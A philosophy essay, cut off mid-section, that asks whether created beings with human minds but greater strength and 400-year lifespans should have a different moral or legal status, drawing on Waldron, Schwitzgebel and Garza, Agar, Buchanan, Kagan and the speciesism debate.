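# Whether beings with human minds but stronger, longer-lived bodies should be treated as a distinct kind

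## What does it mean to treat someone as a distinct kind?

Moral philosophers ask which beings matter for their own sake, how much they matter, and which features make them matter. The disputed cases usually involve minds unlike an ordinary adult's: animals, embryos, newborn babies, people in a permanent coma and, lately, computer systems. But a case can also involve a human mind in a different kind of body. Suppose humans learn to make people who think and feel as humans do but are far stronger and live far longer. Humans would then have to decide whether these people are fellow humans in every way that matters, or another kind of being to whom different rules apply.

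Suppose humans live 80 years, while created beings live 400 years in good health. A created being who began life in 1626 would be dying about now. Created beings are also three times as strong, so if a human can lift at most 40 kilograms, a created being of similar build can lift 120.

By stipulation, the created beings' minds match human minds across the whole range of thought, feeling and character. Their intelligence and kindness vary roughly as much as they do among humans, and nobody could tell from an exchange of letters whether the writer was human. They differ from humans in being stronger, living longer and having been made by humans. This is a strong stipulation, since four centuries of memory might well alter a mind that started out human, but it is worth granting at the outset because it rules out the explanation people would otherwise reach for first, that the created beings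 are cleverer or colder than humans.

Versions of the question are at least two centuries old. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature tells its maker that it ought to be his Adam. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) uses this plea as its epigraph. It also discusses the replicants of the film *Blade Runner* (1982), manufactured adults with invented memories who are biologically almost indistinguishable from humans but have lesser rights. The fugitive replicants in the film are strong, like the created beings this report considers, but they live only four years.

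Academics have mostly discussed such beings within the debate on human enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines enhancement as biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. Its standard examples include steroids for strength and still hypothetical genetic changes that would lengthen life. Philosophers disagree about the moral status of enhanced beings. Agar (2012) argues that there could be "post-persons", whose moral status exceeds a person's, and that it would be bad to create them. Allen Buchanan accepts that people may increase their physical and cognitive powers but denies that there is any higher status for them to reach. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ordinary humans because they would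 control their own mental states and so be less vulnerable. Most of this debate concerns altered minds. Gray mentions strength and stamina but treats changes to the inner life as the ones that affect moral status.

The main uncertainty in the debate on artificial minds is whether a mind is present at all. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues only for a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or robustly agentic. Schwitzgebel and Garza avoid this uncertainty by imagining artificial beings with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering, then asking whether anything else about them could justify a lower standing. The same question applies to the created beings in this report, who have human minds in biological bodies.

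### Moral patients, moral status and persons

A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient, unlike a car, because kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while smashing a car wrongs its owner. Long and colleagues hold that a being is a moral patient if it has morally significant interests, and so can be benefited or harmed. They leave open whether a being could qualify in other ways.

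Moral status is how much, and in what way, a being counts in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has moral status when there are moral reasons, for its own sake, to treat it in some ways and not in others. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, take this to mean that the being's interests count toward that total. Most other philosophers think that moral status also gives a being claims that can hold even when overriding them would increase total welfare. Many of them speak of full moral status, the highest degree, which ordinary adult humans are usually thought to have. All beings with full moral status have it equally, and it brings a very strong presumption against killing them, experimenting on them or making them suffer. On some accounts, it also brings a strong reason to help them and treat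 them fairly.

A person, as the term is used here, is a being with the capacities that give it the moral status of an adult human. Which capacities these are is disputed. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), the opening chapter of a collection edited by Clarke, Zohny and Savulescu, lists proposals including willing, planning for the future, self-awareness, caring, and taking part in communal relationships. It also makes the fair point that using personhood as the criterion for full moral status only replaces one hard problem with another, since we must then work out who is a person.

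In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) take their account of personhood from the political philosopher John Rawls. For Rawls, a person is anyone with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a life worth living. Someone with both capacities is a source of valid claims in her own right. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar insist that such a person is more than a moral patient, because regarding humans only as things that can suffer would leave out most of what they owe one another. The same would be true of any other being with both capacities.

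The created beings pass all of these tests, because each is a test of mind and they have human minds. They are therefore persons if adult humans are.

### Three senses of "distinct kind"

Even so, someone may insist that the created beings are a different kind, and the phrase has at least three meanings.

Treating someone as a distinct kind may mean placing them in a descriptive class, such as a species, a blood group or a risk category. In this sense the created beings plainly are a distinct kind. An insurer who sold them annuities priced from human mortality tables would lose money, because they would live longer than the tables predict.

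Treating someone as a distinct kind may instead mean assigning them a different moral rank. Rank would determine whose interests prevail when both sides have the same thing at stake. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* illustrates this with a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless somebody diverts it onto a track where five sheep are stuck. Most people would think it permissible to divert the trolley, and many would think it obligatory. If the created beings ranked above humans in that way, it might be permissible, or even obligatory, to sacrifice five humans to save one of them.

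Finally, a distinct kind may be a class with rules of its own and no difference in rank. Children are the obvious case.

People easily infer a being's rank from its descriptive class, but the inference is a bad one. Neanderthals differed from modern humans in build, and many biologists place them in a separate species, yet Buchanan suggests that they may have been persons. If a living Neanderthal could talk, make plans and keep promises, knowing her species would not tell us whether we were free to experiment on her. The word "human" makes the mistake easier because it can refer to either a species or a moral standing. The Stanford entry on human enhancement attributes many superficial disagreements to confusion between the two uses. Even if the created beings are not human in the biological sense, that does not determine what anyone owes them.

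Separate rules also don't entail a separate rank. On the usual view, a seven-year-old has full moral status, yet adults may overrule her for her own good in ways that would be outrageous if done to her mother. That doesn't make killing the child any less wrong. The Stanford entry on moral status warns generally against inferring a being's status from the rights it has or from the strength of the reasons for helping it. A parent has a special duty not to kill his own child, in addition to his duty not to kill anyone's, but it doesn't follow that the neighbour's child ranks lower.

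Suppose, for example, that everyone may retire at 65, and that a human then draws a pension for 15 years and a created being for 335. A government might set a separate, later pension age for created beings. They might have good objections, for instance that the rule demands centuries more work from them, but those objections would be about how burdens are shared. The government could adopt the rule and still consistently believe that a created being's life and liberty count for exactly as much as a human's.

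Asking whether to treat the created beings as a distinct kind can mean asking what moral rank they have, how the two groups should share goods and burdens, or what categories the law should use. Answering any one of these questions leaves much of the others open.

### Sortal and condition status

Separate rules can also imply that one group ranks below another. Slave-owning societies gave enslaved people fewer legal rights and defended this by supposing that they had a lower moral status. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has drawn the most useful distinction between rules like these and rules like those for children.

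Courts once dealt with several kinds of person, as Waldron (2009) illustrates with the arrest of the countess of Rutland. In 1606 officers of the law stopped her coach in London and held her for about a week, until she paid a debt of a thousand pounds. The Star Chamber, a royal court, ruled the arrest unlawful. Creditors could have a commoner seized for debt, but not a countess, partly because of her dignity and partly because the law presumed that a noblewoman had enough land to cover her debts. Such systems gave the lowest status to people like the slaves of ancient Athens, whose evidence counted only if the authorities had taken it under torture.

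Waldron calls a standing of this sort a sortal status. People have it because of the sort of person they are, and it is permanent, whatever they do or whatever happens to them. His examples include villeinage (the hereditary bondage of medieval peasants), slavery, the racial categories of apartheid South Africa and of American law from 1776 until at least 1867, and the separate status that some legal systems give to women.

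A condition status, by contrast, follows from a situation that anyone might be in. Some of these situations are stages of life, such as infancy. Others come about by choice, such as marriage and military service, or by misfortune, such as insanity and bankruptcy. Waldron also lists felony and being an alien. A bankrupt has special disabilities and a soldier has special duties, but neither status depends on what sort of person they are.

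On his account, modern legal systems have kept condition statuses and given up nearly all the sortal ones. They recognise a single basic status, and it is a high one. Everybody now has the protection against arrest for debt that the countess had. He writes, "There are not different kinds of person, at least not for human persons."

The qualification at the end of that sentence leaves room for the created beings, though Waldron may not have had anything like them in mind, as his footnote to it mentions only corporations. His later book, *One Another's Equals* (2017), argues that human equality rests on reason, autonomy, moral agency and the ability to love, all of which the created beings have. It would be odd to base equality on those capacities and then deny it to others who share them in full.

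As it stands, a legal category of "created being" looks like a sortal status, because membership depends on origin, as it did for the villein. No human could become a created being, and no created being could stop being one. Childhood and bankruptcy are different, since every adult was once a child and any solvent person may go bankrupt. Permanence alone does not make a status sortal. A person may be blind from birth to death, but rules for blind people still address a condition that could befall anyone.

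The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that a status was just a convenient label for a list of rights and duties. Waldron follows Jeremy Bentham in thinking that some underlying concern connects them. For example, a child's need for care explains both why children cannot make binding contracts and why their parents must provide for them. It is hard to find a concern that would connect the rules for the created beings in this way. Their strength bears on safety and heavy work, and their lifespan bears on pensions and prison terms. Strength and lifespan have little to do with each other, so a single status covering both would group rules connected only by the beings' origin.

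Lawmakers could try to avoid this by basing rules on traits instead of origin, with one rule for anyone who can lift a certain weight, for example, and another for anyone who can expect to live past 200. Humans might also meet these conditions if enhancement became available. Until then, the rules would apply to all of the created beings and to no humans, so they may differ from rules based on origin only in their wording.

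A reviewer of Waldron's book in The New York Review of Books reads it as offering a better test. Special treatment of children or aliens is compatible with equality only if it follows from a principle that applies equally to everyone. "People may draw a pension for the last fifth of their expected lives" is such a principle, even though it gives humans a pension at 64 and created beings one at 320. "Created beings may not vote" is not, or would at least need much more justification. The reviewer doubts that the test always works, and asks how much comfort a Syrian refugee at a closed border should take from hearing that everyone is created equal. The doubt is fair, because a principle can formally apply to everyone and still burden only one group.

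Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and accept a political community containing radically different kinds of persons, which Waldron rejects among humans. They argue that artificial persons would be full persons, but that treating them identically to humans would make little sense, because they would differ from humans in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to continue existing, and why they cooperate. This view coherently combines a sortal category with equal standing. But the case for it depends on how deep the differences go, and the created beings, whose minds are human, would differ from humans in far fewer ways.

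A category that begins as a condition may not stay one. Waldron, in *What Makes Us Equal?*, calls the single-status society possibly "a fragile and reversible achievement" and gives the example of felony in the United States, where many states bar people with a conviction from ever voting again. The law still classes felony as a condition, but the disqualification lasts for life, as a sortal status would. A human convicted at 25 who lives to 80 would go 55 years without a vote, and a created being convicted at the same age who lives to 400 would go 375.

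## If the minds match, can stronger bodies and longer lives change moral status?

Anyone who ranks two beings differently needs a reason for it. Schwitzgebel and Garza build their defence of rights for artificial minds on this demand, in what they call the No-Relevant-Difference Argument:

1. If one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must account for the gap.
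2. There are possible AIs who differ from human beings in no such respect.
3. So there are possible AIs who deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings do.

They defend the first premise on the ground that denying it would make ethics implausibly arbitrary. Suppose a lifeguard counts a drowning created being half as much as a drowning human and, when asked why, says there is no reason. Most people would attribute this to prejudice. The premise also leaves open which differences are relevant, so a Kantian who thinks only rational capacities matter and a utilitarian who thinks only pleasure and pain matter can both accept it.

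Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second premise. For AIs, that premise is a claim about what someone could conceivably build. The created beings are an easier case, because we have stipulated that their minds are human, so only their strength, lifespan and origin remain as possible relevant differences. Their origin raises separate objections, about otherness and about what a creature owes its maker, but we can examine strength and lifespan without settling those.

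Schwitzgebel and Garza also draw the Difference Test from the argument. If you think one kind of being deserves more than another, you should be able to name a relevant difference, and if you can't, others may fairly suspect you of bias. Skin colour, ancestry and wealth fail this test among humans. The test applies equally to a human who puts humans first and to a created being who thinks her 400-year life puts her above people who die at 80.

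David Gunkel, who writes about robots and rights, objects that the argument could do harm. In *Person, Thing, Robot* (2023), he keeps both premises but concludes instead that some possible human beings, like AI systems, deserve no moral consideration. Since the argument does not specify what gives humans their standing, he thinks people could use it to strip humans of rights just as easily as to extend rights to machines. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Gunkel's Criticism of the No-Relevant-Difference Argument for Robot Rights*, rejects the words "just as easily". He reads the argument as a conditional, on which a robot has rights if a human who is similar in every relevant respect has them. Someone sure of the human's rights can infer the robot's, while someone sure that the robot has none can infer that the human has none either. The sensible inference is the one with the more secure starting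 point, and few claims in ethics are more secure than that at least some humans deserve substantial consideration.

He concedes that the principle could be abused. Someone who feels more certain that robots lack moral status than that a despised group has it could use the principle against that group. He suspects that such people would mostly have other motives and would mention robots only as an afterthought.

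The backward argument is even weaker when applied to the created beings. A person may honestly doubt that a robot feels anything, but anyone who grants that the created beings have human minds must also grant that they feel. To be sure that they count for nothing, one would have to be sure that a strong body, a long life or an unusual origin cancels everything their minds contribute to their moral status.

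### Bodies, minds and relationships

Schwitzgebel and Garza also limit what can count as a relevant difference. On their psycho-social view, only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so a body matters to status only through its effects on these properties. Psychological properties include abilities, such as doing mathematics, and conscious experiences, such as feeling pain after an injury. Social properties are facts about relationships, such as being someone's parent or a citizen of some country, whether or not the people involved are aware of them.

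Those effects could be large. If tripling a woman's strength made her incapable of fear, or made everyone she knew avoid her, her status might conceivably change on this view. But it would change because her mind or relationships had changed, and the same would apply to a woman of ordinary strength who went through those changes for another reason.

Schwitzgebel and Garza give two reasons for the view. One is that all the well-known modern secular accounts of moral status rest it on psychological and social properties, such as rational thought, pleasure and pain, and social relationships. *Analysis of the intrinsic value of life* (2025), a paper on synthetic biology, is typical. It starts from Kant's idea that rational beings are ends in themselves and concludes that synthetic humans with rational capacities and personhood would have the same inherent worth as ordinary humans. Schwitzgebel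 and Garza allow that older traditions have more room for exceptions. For example, a theist might suppose that God gave humans a higher status than artificial beings who match them in every psychological and social respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza find this hard to assess, but are inclined to think that such a god would be morally deficient.

Their other reason comes from imagining particular cases in detail, which they consider one of the great benefits of reading science fiction. Readers meet sentient spaceships, simulated people and group minds, and find that they care about how these beings think, feel and treat others, not what the beings are made of.

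Neither reason is conclusive. The agreement among modern theories is weaker evidence than it looks, because theorists have rarely had to consider a human mind in a very different body. The evidence from imagined cases is also limited, since Schwitzgebel and Garza themselves warn against trusting emotional reactions to artificial beings. After watching Honda's robot ASIMO dance and kick a football, Schwitzgebel thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, though he assumes it is no more conscious than a laptop. A skilful novelist can presumably make readers feel the same reluctance about harming a spaceship.

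For strength and lifespan, however, human cases are better evidence, because humans already differ in both. A champion weightlifter can lift more than 200 kilograms, five times as much as someone whose limit is 40, but nobody thinks it worse to murder the weightlifter. A patient who loses most of her strength to a muscle-wasting disease keeps her full moral status. If a boy has a disease that will kill him at 16 and his sister will live to 80, she will live five times as long as he does, which is also the ratio of a created being's lifespan to a human's. Their parents may think this terribly unfair, but they don't conclude that he counts for any less than she does.

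Even extreme physical enhancements don't seem to change moral status on their own. *Weak transhumanism* (2023), a paper on how to tell radical enhancements from moderate ones, considers someone who can run at 100 miles an hour. The enhancement is plainly radical, but if it adds only speed, the claim that it changes the runner's moral status looks "entirely baseless".

The same conclusion follows from Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument about replacement parts. They suppose that doctors replace a small part of a person's brain with an artificial one that contributes identically to her psychology and leaves her relationships as they were. Her rights stay the same. The doctors could repeat the procedure until she was wholly artificial, and she would still have the same rights. Now suppose that a treatment makes a woman one per cent stronger each month and does nothing else. She would be three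 times as strong after about nine years, and her moral status would not have changed in any month. Arguments from small steps are often fallacious, since many negligible changes can add up to a large one. This one is safer because each step leaves her mind exactly as it was, so there are no small mental changes to add up.

The psycho-social view rules out strength in advance but not lifespan, because Schwitzgebel and Garza allow future psychological properties to count as well as present ones. A created being of 30 has 370 years of thoughts, friendships and plans ahead of her, while a human of 30 has 50. The view leaves open whether having more of the same kind of experience ahead of you makes you count for more, but the example of the boy and his sister suggests that it doesn't.

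Extra years plainly affect how much a being stands to lose. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a woman of 80 with ten years left and an artificial twin, similar in all other relevant respects, with a thousand. They think the twin's destruction would arguably be more of a tragedy than the woman's death. One can agree and still hold that the two have the same moral status, just as one can think it sadder when a person dies at 20 than at 90 without ranking the young above the old.

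Ron Sandler argues in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011) that a being's moral status changes only if it is owed a kind of consideration that it was not owed before. He imagines mice with engineered minds who find ordinary handling stressful. Compassion would require researchers to handle them more gently than other mice, but other mice are owed compassion too, so both kinds have the same status. By the same reasoning, needing stronger chairs would not give created beings a different moral status.

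### Equality above a minimum

The No-Relevant-Difference Argument uses human standing as its benchmark, so it depends on humans having a common standing. This is harder to justify than it sounds, because humans differ in intelligence, self-control and fairness as well as in strength. If moral status depends on mental capacities, it is natural to ask why people with greater capacities don't have higher status.

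John Rawls gave the standard answer in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that equality rests on a range property, which everyone above some minimum has equally, however far above it they are. His example is the property of being inside a circle. A point near the centre is no more inside the circle than a point near the edge. Similarly, where the voting age is 18, an 80-year-old is no more entitled to vote than a 19-year-old.

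Rawls's range property for human beings is the capacity for moral personality, which consists of the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good. Anyone who has both to the minimum degree is owed equal justice. Strength is irrelevant because neither capacity depends on it. A person too weak to lift a cup may have a keen sense of justice. Lifespan matters only because people need some years to develop the two capacities, and 80 years is more than enough.

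Critics find the minimum suspicious because it treats losses and gains differently. The philosopher Stan Husi, whose argument Gray summarises, considers someone who has just enough of a property that matters to status, such as rationality. Losing a certain amount would drop her to a lower status, which would make an enormous difference to how others may treat her, but gaining the same amount would leave her status unchanged. Husi thinks it needs a compelling justification to say that rationality matters so much below the minimum and then stops mattering above it, and that nobody has supplied one. He adds that this takes nothing away from the obligation to treat others with full respect.

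In *Basic Equality Revisited*, the political philosopher Ian Carter (2021) bases the justification on what respect involves. He argues that respecting people means not acting on assessments of their basic capacities as agents, provided they are above the minimum, and he calls this opacity respect. For example, an election official checks that a voter is eligible and no more. If the official also graded everyone's political judgement and weighted their votes to match, even voters with high grades might feel insulted, because how well they used their vote would no longer be up to them.

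This places the asymmetry in how people should treat one another rather than in their capacities. But somebody has to look at people's capacities to find out who meets the minimum, so respect can only rule out looking further than necessary. Critics have also complained that range properties merely disguise the differences underneath them. Carter replies that such properties are common in social life, and that one can have moral reasons for attending only to the range property without denying the underlying differences. He adds that a person's moral or political status is, and ought to be, a social construction built on the range property. Whether that is enough depends largely on whether you think people confer moral status on one another or discover it. They can have good reasons to confer it equally, but if they discover it, deciding not to look at the differences doesn't make anyone equal,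 though it may be admirable.

Carter asks people to disregard one another's capacities as agents, and lifting power is not obviously one of those. A warehouse could test how much each worker can carry without disrespecting them in the way he describes. Opacity respect therefore rules out ranking the created beings by their minds, but employers and lawmakers can still take account of their bodies.

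The created beings' equality with humans does not depend on Carter being right. Even if range properties fail and every extra unit of rationality raises a person's status, the resulting ranking would mix the two groups from top to bottom, because the created beings' minds vary about as much as human minds do. A clever human would rank above an average created being, and some humans would rank close to the cleverest created being. Such a ranking would be disastrous for equality, but it would not make the created beings a distinct kind.

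### Could there be a rank above persons?

Someone might accept that the created beings have at least the same moral status as humans and still ask whether their status is higher. Persons rank above sheep on the usual view, and perhaps some beings rank above persons.

Buchanan is the main sceptic. He accepts what he calls the moral equality assumption, that everyone with the characteristics sufficient for being a person has the same moral status. He thinks personhood is a threshold, unlike wealth, which can always increase. On the broadly Kantian account he favours, a being crosses that threshold if it can reason practically, hold others accountable and be held accountable itself. Someone whose practical reasoning was improved would reason better but have the same moral status. Buchanan also complains that nobody has described what a higher threshold would be like, though he admits that failing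 to imagine one doesn't prove the idea incoherent.

David DeGrazia describes "post-persons", beings who might have higher moral status than persons. In his story, set in 2145, members of a genetically modified population each learn ten or twelve languages, remember early childhood clearly and hardly ever suffer from weakness of will. They judge moral questions as well under stress as they do at leisure. They regard ordinary humans much as humans regard dogs. A well-trained dog is slightly accountable, since its owner can expect it to come when called, but humans rank it lower because it is much less accountable than they are. The post-persons rank humans lower for the same reason, because they find human moral conduct haphazard. DeGrazia claims only that they have about as much justification for ranking themselves above persons as persons have for ranking themselves above animals. He tentatively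 prefers to give up ranks altogether and explain differences in treatment by what each being has at stake.

Buchanan answers that such beings would be more admirable than humans but would not have a higher status. In his view, even the cleverest dog is not accountable for its reasons, but once a being is accountable, we must reason with it instead of simply manipulating it, and we may blame it for what it does. He cannot see what comparably important change would follow from being more accountable. This seems to me the crux of their disagreement, and Buchanan has the stronger argument so far, because the beings in DeGrazia's story do everything that persons do, only more reliably.

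None of this supports a different moral status for a being who is merely strong or long-lived, because everything on DeGrazia's list is a feature of the mind. If his post-persons differed from humans only in strength and lifespan, they would have no grounds for calling humans haphazard.

Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, makes the most ambitious case for a moral status higher than that of human persons. He distinguishes strong thresholds, above which no improvement changes a being's status, from weak ones, above which moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds to sort students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in how much Spanish they know, but some people know too much to belong there. Similarly, all human persons may have the same moral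 status without it being the highest.

He also has to explain what a higher status could be, since persons already seem inviolable. He borrows the philosopher Jeff McMahan's idea that inviolability comes in degrees. It may be permissible to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to save a whole town, so saving some number of lives justifies killing an innocent person. If that number were a thousand, it might still be wrong to kill a post-person to save a thousand humans.

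Agar's positive argument is inductive. Philosophers commonly recognise three levels of moral status: rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more. Practical reasoning has no upper limit, so a vast range of minds above the human level is possible. Since the small part of the scale that humans know contains three levels, he thinks the rest probably contains more. He expects humans to be unable to say what the next level requires. In *Why we can't really say what post-persons are* (2012), his reply to DeGrazia, he argues that mere persons cannot understand the criteria for a status above their own, because anyone who grasped the higher form of reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already belong to the higher class. He concludes that humans should defer to beings with better minds about whether a higher status exists, as a weak mathematics student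 defers to a strong one.

The induction is weak, as Agar partly admits. Three levels give only two steps upward, and a scale can continue past its last threshold, as age does after 18. Even if the induction succeeds, it does not extend to strength or lifespan, because both steps are mental, one from no feeling to feeling and the other from feeling to practical reason. An elephant is much stronger than a human, a Greenland shark may live for more than 250 years, and some pines live for thousands, yet nobody infers that they have higher moral status than persons. Strength and lifespan are also within human understanding, since anyone can grasp what it means to lift 120 kilograms or live to 400. If the created beings claimed a higher status, humans would have no reason to defer to them, because their moral judgement would be no better than a human's.

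The answer would matter a great deal if Agar were right. He fears that post-persons could justifiably sacrifice humans to obtain large benefits for themselves, for example in lethal medical experiments like those that humans conduct on monkeys, and he concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible but rejects this conclusion. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans only in justified ways, but predicts how humans would fare from how animals fare now. The comparison is unfair because humans frequently mistreat animals. A fair one would require knowing how monkeys would fare if humans always treated them as they should, and compensated them for harm where morality required it.

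Douglas adds that even uncompensated harm might be outweighed. He imagines a world with all the present animals but no persons, where someone with godlike powers must decide whether to add persons. The animals would be worse off, but many of the persons would have rich lives, and it is not at all clear that adding them would be wrong. He thinks the same might be true of post-persons. But his reply is about whether to create higher beings, and it gives no new reason to think that a strong body would make someone a higher being.

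Two writers do connect moral status with physical toughness, but they reach opposite conclusions. Sandler suggests, very tentatively, that eliminating physical dependencies and vulnerabilities might give humans a new moral status. Gray ranks less vulnerable beings lower, and counts both physical and mental vulnerability to harm. In Gray's example of a sinking ship, enhanced passengers who can switch off fear and pain should board the lifeboats last.

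The created beings would not satisfy Sandler's condition, because they can still drown, starve and break their necks. Gray's principle has no clear implication for their status. Their strength would lower it by protecting them from some injuries, but their lifespan would raise it, because an early death would deprive them of centuries of life. The principle also looks wrong as an account of status. A heavyweight boxer needs less protection from muggers than a frail pensioner does, and the police may reasonably pay more attention to the pensioner's street, but murdering the boxer is no less serious than murdering the pensioner.

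### Kagan's graded status

Shelly Kagan thinks that some beings with moral standing count more than others. In *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism*, Ouyang (2024) explains that, for Kagan, a being has moral standing if it can feel pleasure and pain or has preferences about how its life goes. How much it counts depends on how developed its psychological capacities are, so on his view the same pain matters more in a person than in a pig. If a being already has some standing, capacities that it will develop, or could have developed but for some accident, can also raise its status.

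Kagan's main argument is that giving animals the same status as humans would have absurd consequences for distribution. Principles of equality would apply to animals too, and since most animals are much worse off than most humans, humans would have to devote most of their resources to them. Ouyang suspects that finding this absurd is a bias of the powerful, and remarks that a Chinese emperor would have found it just as absurd to give most of his wealth to his subjects. By the same reasoning, if the created beings came to dominate humans and found it obvious that their own interests mattered more, that feeling would be poor evidence that they did.

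The best-known objection to Kagan is that his theory seems to make some ordinary adults count for more than others, because their capacities differ. He replies that moral rules have to suit the people who use them, and humans can't detect or apply thousands of levels of status. On his view, the true system therefore has only a few levels, with all unimpaired adults on the same one. Ouyang objects that cleverer creatures could manage more levels. He imagines an alien who assigns one man, Luka, a status of 1 and another, Peter, a status of 1.1, while humans assign both of them 1. Suppose that Luka's remaining life is worth 1.05 and Peter's is worth 1. If we multiply each value by the man's status, a doctor who follows the alien system should save Peter (1.1 against 1.05), and one who follows the human system should save Luka (1.05 against 1). Kagan's reply implies that both systems are literally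 true, which Ouyang reasonably finds implausible.

The dispute over whether moral status comes in steps matters less for the created beings than it might seem, because Kagan grades status by minds and theirs match ours. If there are steps, the created beings have the same status as humans, and if status varies continuously, it varies among individuals in both groups. Strength doesn't affect status on this view. Lifespan could affect it through potential capacities, if four centuries allowed a mind to develop abilities that no human ever reaches, but then the minds would no longer match.

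A longer life does affect the total in Ouyang's multiplication. If each year of good life counts as one unit, and a human and a created being, both aged 30, each have a status of 1, the human's future comes to 50 and the created being's to 370. The totals differ even though the two have equal status, because the value of a life and the status of the person living it are separate factors. Whether a rescuer should add up years this way is disputable, but doing so does not rank one kind above the other.

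### Three routes to superhuman standing

Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), considers three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human.

A being might have a higher moral status than humans if it had far more of something that already matters, such as happiness, rationality or the ability to flourish in friendship and work. Schwitzgebel objects that people don't normally think a moody person who feels stronger joys and sorrows deserves more consideration than a placid one, or a more rational person more than a less rational one. If reaching a certain level is enough for full status, then superhumans who exceed it are humans' equals. To rank higher, a being would need so much more of the relevant quality that it differed in kind, or enough that it deserved greater weight in practice despite having the same formal status.

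Physical strength is not the kind of quality that affects moral status. Lifespan comes closer, since a created being may have five times as many happy days as a human. But she is no more capable of happiness on any given day, and having more days is not a difference in kind. At most, she might deserve greater weight in practice when many years are at stake, because she would benefit more. Philosophers discuss similar claims about imaginary beings who get far more pleasure than others from the same resources.

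A being might instead have some capacity that humans lack and can't conceive of. A sea turtle could never understand cryptocurrency, and there may be features of the world that humans are equally unable to understand. Schwitzgebel thinks that people who trace moral standing to several capacities have no clear reason to believe that humans possess them all. He can describe this possibility only in the abstract, but the created beings clearly aren't an example of it, because humans, and even sea turtles, already have some strength and live for some length of time.

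His remaining argument relies on beings that are hard to count. A "fission-fusion monster" could split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and there might be no right answer to whether it should count as one person or a hundred. For some purposes, people might decide to give it more weight than a single human. The created beings are easy to count, because each has one mind and one body throughout its life. Their longer lives are not a good reason to count each of them as several people, because if a 400-year life counted as five human lives, a woman who lives to 80 would count for five times as much as her brother who died at 16.

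## Does it matter that they are another species, or that humans made them?

Someone can accept that a strong body and a long life don't change moral status and still rank the created beings below humans, because they belong to another species or because humans made them.

### Would they be another species?

Biologists have proposed more than twenty definitions of a species. Whether the created beings count as another species depends on the definition and on how humans made them. Engineers might edit the genes of human embryos, so that each being grew from a human egg and sperm, or they might write a genome on a computer and assemble the first cell from chemicals.

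The usual textbook definition puts two populations in the same species if their members can have fertile offspring together in natural conditions. Created beings grown from edited embryos could probably have children with humans, since changes to a modest number of genes need not prevent it. But engineers could prevent it by rearranging the chromosomes, which would create a new species without changing the beings' minds. A being assembled from chemicals would count as human under this definition if its genome were close enough to a human one, even though it had no human ancestors. Biologists don't always follow the definition even for natural populations. Many classify Neanderthals and modern humans as separate species, although the two had children together and most people outside Africa still carry a little Neanderthal DNA.

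Other biologists define a species by descent, as one branch of the tree of life. By this definition, beings made from human cells would be human, or would start a new branch of the human line if they bred only among themselves for long enough. Beings built from scratch could never be human, however exact the copy, just as an animal assembled in a laboratory to match a tiger atom for atom would not be a tiger.

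We can also treat a species as a cluster of traits that usually occur together, none of them essential. If the created beings have human faces and hands as well as human minds, they probably fall within the human cluster despite their strength and lifespan. Counting genes instead of visible traits could change the answer, because a being built from scratch might look and think like a human but have very different DNA.

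| Definition | Made from human cells | Built from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding | Human, unless the engineers changed the chromosomes too much | Human only if able to have fertile children with humans |
| Shared ancestry | Human, or a new branch of the human line | Not human |
| Cluster of traits | Probably human | Human by looks and mind, perhaps not by genes |

Humans could create two beings with the same mind, strength and lifespan, growing one from an edited human embryo and assembling the other from chemicals. If descent defines the species, only the one from the embryo is human. It would be very odd if murdering the assembled one were therefore less serious.

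The philosopher Travis Timmerman uses two imagined cases to challenge the view that moral status depends on species. Anomaly has human parents, but a massive mutation has left her with non-human DNA and unable to have a child with a human. She looks like any other baby and will have roughly the mind of a dog. Irene is a cognitively disabled human with a similar mind. A villain's potion makes her look exactly like a dog but leaves her human DNA intact. Anomaly is not human if genes define the species, and Irene is not human if visible traits define it. Someone who ties moral status to species must therefore rank one of them below other humans, which Timmerman finds absurd. He concludes that people who call themselves speciesists don't really believe in speciesism.

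In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) doubts that such people would change their minds. He expects them to insist that Anomaly and Irene are obviously human, and that the scientific definitions fail to capture the ordinary notion of a human. He is probably right about how people would react. But an ordinary notion loose enough to include Anomaly and Irene may well include the created beings too, since they joke, grieve and keep promises as humans do. Anyone who wants to exclude the created beings would have to say what the ordinary notion is and why it matters.

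### The dispute over speciesism

Peter Singer made speciesism a central topic in ethics with *Animal Liberation* (1975), which compares it to racism and sexism. The debate since then has been about animals, whose minds differ from most human minds, so it is hard to tell how much species matters by itself. The created beings remove that difficulty because they have human minds. Suppose a human and a created being have each broken an arm and are in equal pain, and a doctor has one dose of painkiller. A speciesist would give it to the human because she is human, but on Singer's view the doctor has no reason to favor either patient.

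Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, sets out Singer's argument as follows:

1. We should give equal consideration to like interests.
2. If so, we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.
3. So we should give equal consideration to the equal interests of humans and non-humans.

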